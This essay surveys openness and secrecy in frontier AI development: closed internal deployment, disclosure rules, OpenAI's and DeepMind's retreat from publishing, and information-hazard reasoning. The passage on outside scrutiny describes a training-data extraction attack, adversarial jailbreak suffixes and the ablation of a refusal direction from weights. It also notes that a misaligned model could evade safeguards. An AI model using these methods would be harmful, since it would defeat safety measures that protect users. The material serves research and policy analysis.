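# Openness and secrecy in AI development: the case for and against long closed-door periods

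## What can be disclosed, to whom and when

Openness in AI development is the extent to which the companies that build AI models let other people see their methods, use the models and check that they are safe. Some developers post a finished model for anyone to download, while others sell access and keep the design secret. The leading companies also run models that nobody outside can use, and the public may hear of these only months later, sometimes through a leak. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether to permit such closed periods, and for how long. They often misunderstand each other because "open" and "closed" can refer to different acts.

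### How a frontier model comes into use

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Like nearly all current models, it is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units whose connections vary in strength. The strengths are numbers called weights. Training software repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough suitable chips can run the model.

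*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose advisers include nominees from more than 30 countries, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. Next comes pre-training, which gives the model its broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with narrower sets of examples and by rewarding good answers. Engineers then combine it with other software, such as a chat window or a filter for harmful content. The fifth stage is deployment, and the sixth is monitoring and updating the system once people use it.

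Developers can deploy a model externally, to customers or the public, or internally, for their own work. Internal deployment usually comes first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) puts the interval before a possible release at weeks or months, during which the company tests and revises the model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. Outsiders tend to learn of a model only at the end of this interval. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected to this practice in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), arguing that the public bears risks it has not heard of.

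The stages are less distinct in practice than on paper. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes several versions of the model that existed during training, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Staff began using an early version before the final one was ready. A rule that applied "after training" or "before internal use" would therefore have to specify which version it covers.

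### Objects, audiences and dates

A developer can disclose at least seven different things, and each lets an outsider do something different.

| Object | What it includes | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and code | Network design, training recipe, software | Reproduce the technique or improve on it |
| Data | Training material and its origins | Look for private or dangerous content; check whether test questions slipped into training |
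| Weights | The model itself | Run it, study its internals, retrain it, strip out its safeguards |
| Existence and capabilities | The fact that there is such a model; its test results | Prepare for its effects; estimate how fast the developer is moving |
| Internal uses | Tasks, degree of autonomy, share of computing power | Judge how far the model shapes its successors |
| Safety evidence | Tests of behaviour and dangerous abilities; safeguards and attempts to defeat them | Check the developer's claims about risk |
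| Incidents | Accidents, thefts, unintended actions | Learn from the failure; hold the developer to account |

Access to one part of an AI system seldom gives an outsider access to the others. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) surveys earlier frameworks, including one that starts by distinguishing access to training data from access to source code. Firms often publish a technical paper or a "model card" with a new model, but these typically contain too little information for anyone to rebuild it, according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers, found them most opaque about training data, computing power, and the use and impact of their main models after release.

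Companies have no settled format for disclosing how they use their models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they state which tasks these models perform and whether the models typically run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Companies would also report what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access. Developers can report a model's capabilities only if they can measure them. In August 2026, Anthropic said it was less confident than before in its assessment of one internal model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

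Presenting a model's output sometimes reveals that the model exists. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, that came from an unreleased "research" version of Claude. Readers of the news learned that the model existed and had one remarkable ability, but they gained no access to it and no evidence about its safety.

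Who receives information matters as much as what is disclosed. Anything a company publishes also reaches its rivals, and Charnock and colleagues worry that news of a large shift of computing power towards internal work could lead competitors to do the same. Details of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend), get around them. They propose giving the public high-level summaries and sharing the sensitive parts only with regulators or with outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements.

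Anthropic has worked in roughly this way. In its *2025 pilot risk report*, the company redacted passages that it thought would help misuse or reveal commercially sensitive facts without enough public benefit. METR and an internal review team saw the full text, and Anthropic asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. For METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic also supplied a supplementary document that it did not publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on outside assessors who work inside a company, describes disclosure arrangements that range from total silence about the review to detailed, continuing public reports. In one intermediate arrangement, the developer can block publication of the findings but must disclose that the review took place, along with its purpose and dates.

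A model kept secret from the public may already be familiar to a few dozen well-placed people, including customers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that Anthropic was already testing Mythos with "early access customers" when a misconfigured website revealed the model in March 2026. The exposed files also described an invitation-only retreat at which European chief executives would try unreleased Claude capabilities.

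Before training, a developer could publish forecasts of what the model will be able to do and the conditions under which the developer would stop. Before internal use, it could give selected staff and government agencies a system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks), as Stix and colleagues recommend. Developers usually make their disclosures on the day of release. Periodic reports, such as Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), follow a schedule that doesn't depend on releases. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing test scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Even periodic reports lag behind events, as Anthropic's August report did by describing the situation on 15 July. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

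Disclosure can also come long after the fact. In 2023 an Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out, the company had a model that was just as capable. Delay is sometimes deliberate and defensible. METR compares it to the handling of software flaws, which researchers commonly report privately first so that someone can fix them before attackers read about them.

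### Openness, transparency, release and closed doors

This section distinguishes four practices. *Openness of research* means publishing methods, code, data or findings so that others can reproduce the work and build on it. *Transparency* means giving outsiders information about a model, its risks or its uses, whether or not they can use the model. *Release* means making a model available to outsiders, as a service or as downloadable weights. *Closed-door development* means training, testing and using a model inside a company while outsiders cannot use it and may not know it exists.

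Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted (people use the model on the developer's own site), through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. People often call both of the last two "open source". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes them: a fully open model comes with its source code, weights, training data and documentation, whereas a downloadable one comes with only some components, usually including the weights.

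Each of the four can occur without the others. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to paying users in June 2026 without open research, since *Behold Mythos!* (2026) lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Meta described its code-writing tool TestGen-LLM in an academic paper but, according to Stix and colleagues, deployed it only inside the company. Three cases illustrate the remaining combinations.

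Meta's Llama models, an example that Bengio and colleagues use, come with downloadable weights but without the training code or data. Anyone with the hardware can run such a model, modify it and examine its internals, and Meta cannot recall the copies. But outsiders cannot retrain it from scratch or check directly whether it did well on a test because the questions were in its training data. The release is therefore far-reaching, but the research is only partly open. Meta could also release these weights and still be either open or secretive about other matters, such as what it does with its newer models. Developers of open models as a group score above average on the Transparency Index, so releasing weights and being transparent are correlated to some extent, but neither guarantees the other.

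Anthropic documented its model Claude Mythos Preview at length but withheld it from the public. It opened an early version to its staff on 24 February 2026. The leak came 30 days later, and on 7 April the company published the system card, with test results, safety findings and an account of some of the misbehaviour seen in early internal versions. The card describes the training data in a few general sentences. Anthropic said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, but that its own safety policy had not required it to hold the model back. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page describes the programme that gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. On 9 June, fifteen weeks after internal use began, the company released Fable 5, a model of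 the same class with added safeguards, to general users, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Secret models can be cited as examples only after they become known. The most useful recent example is "Model 2". The public did not know of it until Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026, although staff were already using it heavily for coding, for agentic work (long tasks that the model carries out by itself) and for generating data. In the report, Anthropic said it had no plans to release the model. Axios also quotes the company's explanation that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory models that it never intends to release. The disclosure brought some transparency, but development remained closed-door, and nobody outside the company gained access. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic revealed a good deal in the report that it had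 no obligation to disclose. Known cases therefore come disproportionately from voluntary disclosures and leaks, so they are a poor guide to how many secret models exist.

### Three kinds of closed period

When critics say that a company is "sitting on" a model, they may mean any of three situations, and the risks differ in each.

In the simplest case, the weights are in storage and nobody runs the model, so the company gains no knowledge or labour from it. The remaining danger is theft. METR points out that training is harder to undo than deployment in this respect, because a company can shut down a public service or bar its own staff from a model, but a thief can take the weights as long as a copy exists.

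A company may instead run the model only for safety tests, to find out what it does and to build safeguards. Mythos Preview was in roughly this state for 24 hours, while Anthropic held an internal review to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems before staff in general could use it. OpenAI's speech model Voice Engine is a partial but much longer example. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI finished the model in late 2022, made it public in early 2024, and in the meantime used the prototype for safety research and to design safeguards.

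The third situation is a closed period in which the model helps to build its successor by writing code, running experiments or producing training data. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview describes heavy use of the model for coding and data generation while the public had no access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment because what a company does with its best model today affects which products exist later and how soon. Outsiders see no change during such a period, even though the developer's capability may be growing quickly.

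All three look the same from outside because there is no product and often no announcement. A model can also move between them overnight, as Mythos Preview did when its review ended. Testing and building also overlap, because a researcher who finds out why a model cheats on its tasks and fixes the problem has probably made the model more useful too. An outsider therefore can't tell from the length of a closed period, or from the gap between a company's best internal and best released models, whether the time went into caution or acceleration. They would also need to know about internal use, which developers have the least established practice of reporting.

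### What a law could require

A legislature could in principle compel any of the seven disclosures, to any audience and at any date. The lightest duties are to provide information. A law might require developers to publish their safety policies, notify a regulator that a model above some threshold exists, report incidents by a deadline, or summarise their safety evidence in public and supply the rest in confidence. It might also give auditors a right of entry or protect employees who report concerns. California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also address internal use.

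Requiring companies to share their research would go further, because competitors could use it. Requiring a developer to release the model itself to outsiders, perhaps through a supervised service or as weights, would go further still. A law could also make permission depend on disclosure, for example by forbidding internal use until a regulator had received the test results.

Any duty to disclose needs a triggering event. Release is a more practical trigger than internal deployment, because everyone can see a release happen, while internal deployment is hard to distinguish from experimentation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that current rules blur the line between "research", which they exempt, and "deployment", which they regulate, so a company could run an operational system without incurring any obligation.

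The reach of a reporting duty also depends on how internal deployment is defined. Stix and colleagues limit it to systems available only to the organisation that developed them. Charnock and colleagues include any model that performs privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can also use it. Under the narrower definition, a reporting duty could lapse on the day a model went on sale, even if the company were still using it to write the training code for the next one.

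## The case for open research, and how far leading developers have left it

The argument that researchers should share what they find is much older than AI. In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought governed how scientists behave. He called one "communism", by which he meant that discoveries belong to the scientific community and the discoverer can claim only recognition. Merton regarded secrecy as the opposite of this norm. Another of his norms, organised scepticism, depends on sharing in practice, because scientists can't examine a claim without seeing the evidence.

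Merton was describing an ideal, and scientists do not always live up to it. When Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks, in work he published in 1974, he found that many also defended the opposite conduct, including guarding results until they could claim them. Merton himself noticed that common ownership fitted badly with an economy that treats technology as private property. Companies do most frontier AI research, so an appeal to scientific custom will not settle much. Advocates of openness need reasons that apply to a business, and their case comes down to roughly these premises:

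- Outsiders find errors that insiders miss.
- A result counts as knowledge only if other people can repeat it.
- Safety methods reduce risk only where developers adopt them, and developers can't adopt a method they have never seen.
- Shared results limit the power of the few firms that would otherwise control advanced AI.

If all four hold, developers should publish their methods and findings unless they have a strong reason not to. But the evidence is stronger for some than for others, and they do not all call for the same kind of disclosure.

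### What outsiders have found

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data. The researchers asked it to repeat one word, such as "poem", forever. After many repetitions the model began producing other text, some of it copied word for word from its training data, including real people's contact details. To show that these passages were copied, the researchers searched for them in several terabytes of text from public datasets. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200 in fees. They told OpenAI privately and published about 90 days later.

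The team needed only the access that any paying customer had, though it also relied on open data to confirm the result. Other discoveries have required a model's weights, which let a researcher calculate how a small change in the input would alter the output, and so search systematically for harmful inputs. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues did this with Vicuna, a small model with public weights. They searched for strings of near-gibberish that made the model comply when added to a forbidden request. The same strings also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen, succeeding on up to 88% of test requests to GPT-3.5 and 54% to GPT-4, but on only 2% to Claude 2.

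For *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues recorded the internal activity of 13 open chat models as the models processed harmful and harmless instructions. The average difference between the two sets of recordings gave them a single pattern for each model. When they erased this pattern, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Safety training that had looked thorough from outside therefore depended on something that a person with the weights could easily remove. Publishing the finding also showed people how to remove it, which is one reason some researchers would restrict such work.

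These cases support the premise about errors, with two qualifications. First, a developer may have known of a flaw and shipped the model anyway, so the cases show only that flaws got past safeguards and into products. Second, none of the teams had the weights of a frontier model. One team needed only chat access, and the others used smaller open models. The argument from scrutiny therefore supports letting outsiders test models, and keeping some good open models available, more than it supports making every developer publish its best one. It also counts against closed periods, because volunteers can't query the model to look for flaws.

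Even when a model is on sale, outsiders face obstacles. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, argue that independent researchers lack legal protection and an established channel for reporting what they find. Many stay silent, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. The strings that Zou's team found show that a weakness in one company's model can turn up in another's, so the other developers need to know too. Longpre and Appel want developers to promise not to take action against researchers who act in good faith, and to pay rewards for reported flaws. They also want a central body to pass reports on to every affected firm.

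### Could hired auditors do the same work?

A developer may reply that it doesn't need to open anything to the public because it can pay experts to look for errors under a confidentiality agreement. This is a good reply when the model is unreleased, because an auditor inside the company can examine it months before any customer can. Leading developers have begun to accept such auditors.

An outside reviewer's findings help other people only if the reviewer can publish them. In October 2026 Reuters reported, citing two people who knew about the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought strict control over what reviewers could make public (summarised in Stan 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The companies feared that reviewers would expose trade secrets or carry them to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company staff watch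 the reviewers and barring reviewers from working at two developers at once. That ban would protect secrets, but it would also stop the same people from comparing two companies' safety practices.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, and that reviewers could disclose when it had made large cuts. One of the two sources thought Anthropic's talks with some reviewers had progressed by 8 October. The terms were evidently still changing, so readers of any particular audit would need to find out which terms applied to it.

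Audits also differ from open scrutiny in who chooses the questions. A company is unlikely to pay someone to make its chatbot repeat "poem" forever, but researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT that way. Public access lets thousands of people try ideas that nobody would have commissioned, and some of them work for competitors and have a strong incentive to find flaws. Several members of the team that extracted ChatGPT's data were at Google DeepMind. Hired auditors are a useful addition to these people, but can replace them only while a model is unavailable to everyone else. Even a perfectly independent auditor would not help much with the other premises, which depend on other people being able to use the results.

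### Repeatable results, shared methods and the power of a few firms

The premise about repetition is too strong if taken literally, because a company can know that a training technique works without telling anyone. But it can't give other people much reason to believe it. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies the reliability of science, pointed out in 2015 that the blood-testing company Theranos had almost no peer-reviewed research to support its claims. 许 (2026) recalls in the China Science Daily article *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* that Theranos later turned out to be a fraud. Mathematicians can check some results without using the model that produced them, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came from an unreleased Claude model, but most claims about a model's safety can't be checked this way.

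Few people could afford the chips to rebuild a frontier model, even from a complete recipe, so repeatability mostly means being able to rerun the tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that developers test their main models extensively but often leave out details that outsiders need to reproduce the results. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, had trouble comparing models that four companies released around the start of September 2026. The companies often tested different things, and where they reported the same benchmark, they might have used different versions, tools or settings. Customers can partly make up for these gaps by running their own tests on a released model, but they can't test a model that stays inside the company.

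At least one safety method spread because its inventors published it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere, showed how to train a system towards a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. People watched pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair. A second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward in training. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Rival companies later used versions of the method to make language models more helpful and less likely to produce harmful answers.

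The same technique helped turn language models into products people wanted to buy. That complicates the obvious compromise of publishing safety research and keeping the rest secret, because a method can belong to both categories. The premise still supports this compromise more than it supports full openness. A rival that wants to copy a safeguard needs to know how it works, but seldom needs the design of the whole model. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warns in 许's article that AI research may speed up dangerous models whether researchers publish it or keep it secret.

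Google's history is the best evidence that publishing research can disperse power. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design on which today's large language models are built. OpenAI used that design for its GPT models and overtook Google with ChatGPT. Google had patented some aspects of the technology, but the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla says in 许's article that "nobody paid Google for it". If Google had kept the design secret, it might have faced no competition for some time.

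However, the organisations that benefited were those that could afford to use the idea. OpenAI (2024) recalls realising in early 2017, when it was still a non-profit, that it would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power. Publishing a method can help several firms catch up with the leader without giving a university or a small country the means to join them. (Whether several rivals are safer than one leader is a separate dispute.) The premise is only partly true, because shared research makes it harder for a single company to monopolise a technique but does little about the concentration of chips and money.

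### OpenAI, from founding promise to GPT-4

OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015. In its founding announcement, it promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world.

Within a month, OpenAI's leaders were privately expecting something else. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, a link to a blog post and warned that making AI open source would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the post's argument for Musk and the other founders. If AI improves very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then OpenAI would, by publishing everything, help an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind.

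Sutskever concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, after Musk had sued the company, to show that he had agreed. In the full text, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes".

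The company publicly moved towards this position over the following years. In its 2018 charter, it wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing and make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. In 2019 it released its language model GPT-2 in stages, citing the risk of misuse. In 2020 it did not release the weights of GPT-3, but it published a long paper that gave the model's size and described its training data.

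With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI stopped publishing even that. The technical report contained test results and a discussion of risks but nothing on the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models". Sutskever told The Verge that week that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past. The company did publish the weights of two language models in August 2025, its first such release since GPT-2, but not their training data.

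### DeepMind's publication rules and the wider industry

For years, large technology companies recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that after the release of ChatGPT, leading companies began asking staff to keep advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication, and one of them could not imagine the company publishing the transformer work now. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to researchers, the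 laboratory had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse, as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. The argument from outside scrutiny relies on the latter kind of research. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that DeepMind employees in London were increasingly frustrated by legally binding limits on what they may say.

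If Sutskever was right that openness attracts researchers, such rules should lead some staff to leave a laboratory. DeepMind has become less attractive. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the firm Zeki Data, which found that DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in mid-2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, but the rules are unlikely to be the main cause. Current and former staff also mentioned larger pay offers, valuable shares in rival companies and a turn from open-ended science to products. Of those who left in the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, neither of which publishes how it makes its best models. Recruitment may once have pushed companies towards openness,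 but it now seems to put little pressure on them to publish.

Most younger companies have published no research of their own. In a July 2026 preprint, Ioannidis and his team looked for research papers from all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some time between 1998 and 2025. They counted only papers with a company researcher as first or corresponding author, which suggests a leading role, and more than half of the companies had none. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40% of citations in the dataset, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers.

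These numbers somewhat overstate how little companies share, because the team did not count blog posts or technical reports, where companies now announce much of their work. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said that the venue matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for other people to verify the work and build on it. GPT-4's technical report would fail that test even if a journal had published it.

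### Measuring disclosure

The most systematic measurements come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. They give each developer one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, such as disclosing the computing power it used in training. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources that go into a model, including data, labour and energy. Another 30 cover the model, its risks and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Developers can contest or supplement their scores before publication.

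| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports submitted by the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Company reports for seven; the researchers' own search for six | 41 | 95 |

Part of the brief improvement in the table, and part of the collapse that followed, comes from changes in method. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, in which they disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that in 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added four companies they had not scored before, two of which, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last place with 14 points.

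Some of the evidence of decline does not depend on the scoring rules. In 2025, 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the six companies with scores in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two, and a harder test can't easily explain that reversal. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 in one year. But IBM's 95 is the highest score in the Index's history, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, also improved markedly.

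The Index measures transparency about a company's flagship model, so it is a poor measure of closed-door development. A developer could earn a high score for its public model while secretly using a much stronger one. The Index also gives equal credit for disclosures of unequal importance, such as how much water a training run consumed and which outside experts tested the model for danger.

### Commercial, legal and safety motives

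Developers may withhold research because they want to keep an advantage over rivals, fear lawsuits, or think the information is dangerous. A company with several of these reasons will naturally mention the most respectable one. But these motives would lead to different patterns of secrecy, so a company's pattern offers some evidence of its actual motive.

Commercial motives are the main explanation for this secrecy. A six-month embargo preserves a head start over competitors, but it does little against misuse unless someone uses that time to prepare a defence. Safety concerns also don't explain why a laboratory would hold back a paper merely because it made the laboratory's own model look weak. Sutskever's answer about GPT-4 is unusually direct evidence of commercial motives, because he ranked competition above safety even though safety would have been the more flattering answer. In Xu's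 article, Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, points to an underlying cause. A drug company can publish a discovery and still profit from it through patents, whereas an AI company often gains very little by disclosing a technical advance.

The Index results also fit this explanation. The four developers that sell mainly to other businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing their data, computing power and other inputs. Business customers may ask for this information before they buy. Firms such as IBM may also have less to hide, because they are not competing to build the most capable model.

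The legal motive is harder to isolate. In every edition of the Index, developers have been secretive about training data, particularly about copyright, licences and personal information, where disclosure is most likely to help someone suing them. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. But a good dataset is also a commercial asset, so a company might conceal its sources even if it didn't fear lawsuits. Copyright also can't explain why Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three other developers scored zero in 2025 on basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

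The evidence that OpenAI's safety motive was sincere is stronger for its early years than for later ones. Sutskever made the safety argument for closing in a private email years before the company had a product to protect, and in the same email he gave a self-interested reason for staying open a while longer. By 2023 OpenAI still had a safety reason for secrecy, but it also had a strong commercial one. Developers also now leave out much that safety doesn't explain, such as how they pay the people who label their data and how their models affect the economy, neither of which would help anyone build a weapon.

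A developer worried mainly about danger would withhold hazardous details and publish freely about risks, and some disclosure does follow that pattern. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, describe AI companies as rushing towards more transparency. They give the example of Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models, which covers cases such as a domestic surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Both have an interest in the trend, because Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope has it as a client. A company can publish a report like Anthropic's without giving competitors anything to copy, which is probably why this kind of openness has grown while the publication of methods has shrunk.

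## Dangerous findings and the case for withholding them

Commercial motives account for most of the secrecy at leading developers, but the safety argument for secrecy may still be sound. That argument is usually that criminals, terrorists or hostile states might misuse what a company publishes.

The argument for withholding a finding or model works only if releasing it would give attackers an ability they lack and help them more than it helps defenders. Withholding it must also delay attackers by a useful amount of time, and the delay must do more good than harm, since everyone else goes without the finding or model too. The justifiable length of a closed period depends mostly on what the delay achieves and what harm it does, though disputes about secrecy tend to focus on whether something is dangerous.

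### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as the danger that true information, if it spreads, will hurt people or help somebody to hurt them. He set aside false information, though it can also hurt people.

Several of Bostrom's types of information hazard apply to AI. A *data hazard* comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A model's weights are a data hazard in this sense, because anyone who can run them has the model's abilities. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs. Sometimes just showing that something is possible is enough. An *attention hazard* arises when somebody points out which of many public facts is most useful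 for doing harm. All three can contribute to an *enemy hazard*, in which an opponent grows stronger by learning something.

Bostrom also lists a *competitiveness hazard*, in which information strengthens a rival, even one that means no harm. A company that calls its training recipe an information hazard may therefore be using the term correctly, even if it is only protecting its market share.

Bostrom notes that secrecy can itself attract attention, because an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable and invest more in it. His paper catalogues such harms but does not try to weigh them against the benefits of information. Weighing them for a particular finding requires knowing who would use it and how.

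### When publication favours the attacker

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research does more for people who want to misuse it than for people who want to prevent misuse. How much publication helps attackers depends largely on whether they would have acquired the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. It helps them most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves.

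Defenders also have to understand and apply the finding, and they need a remedy. Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many more people will work on a remedy after publication, whether an effective one is possible, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

The case for disclosure is strong for software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret gives less protection than it seems to.

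Defenses against biological threats are often slow to develop. Scientists have no vaccine against HIV after decades of work, and they might be no quicker with a newly designed virus. Knowing how to make a weapon may also do little to help defend against it. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. Physical systems can be slow to repair as well. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with one ordinary key could work out the master key to a whole building, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys.

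Social weaknesses are even harder to patch, because they are often useful habits. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and they succeeded because people recognise one another by voice. Nobody can remove this habit with an update, or would want to. Automatic detection helps only partly. Researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study the problem found that after a detector had filtered its articles, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

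Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They left out the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion is only one input to a decision about publishing. They were also writing when the main worry was machine-written text. Models can now find software flaws, so part of AI misuse has moved into computer security, where patches work best. But a model that finds thousands of flaws at once may overwhelm the people who write the patches.

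The case for withholding also depends on what would be published. An original insight mainly helps experts who were already close to it, while working code helps people with less skill. Model weights help people who could not afford the training. A developer can therefore publish a general result and withhold the tool if attackers lack the means to build the tool from the result.

### Marginal risk

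*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging models with public weights by their *marginal risk*, the danger they add to what people can already do with closed models or older technology. A chatbot adds little danger by repeating instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, even if the instructions are dangerous.

Kapoor and colleagues' test has six steps. An assessor first specifies the threat. The next two steps set a baseline by establishing how large the risk is without open models and which defences already exist. The assessor then gives evidence of the added risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When they applied the test to earlier studies of threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, Kapoor and colleagues found too little evidence to say how much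 risk open models added. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

Under this test, five developers in turn could each release a model slightly more dangerous than the one before. Each could truthfully say that it added little, though together they would have added a great deal of danger. Shevlane and Dafoe anticipated a version of this problem. They argued that researchers should ignore the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and ask which decision the whole field ought to make.

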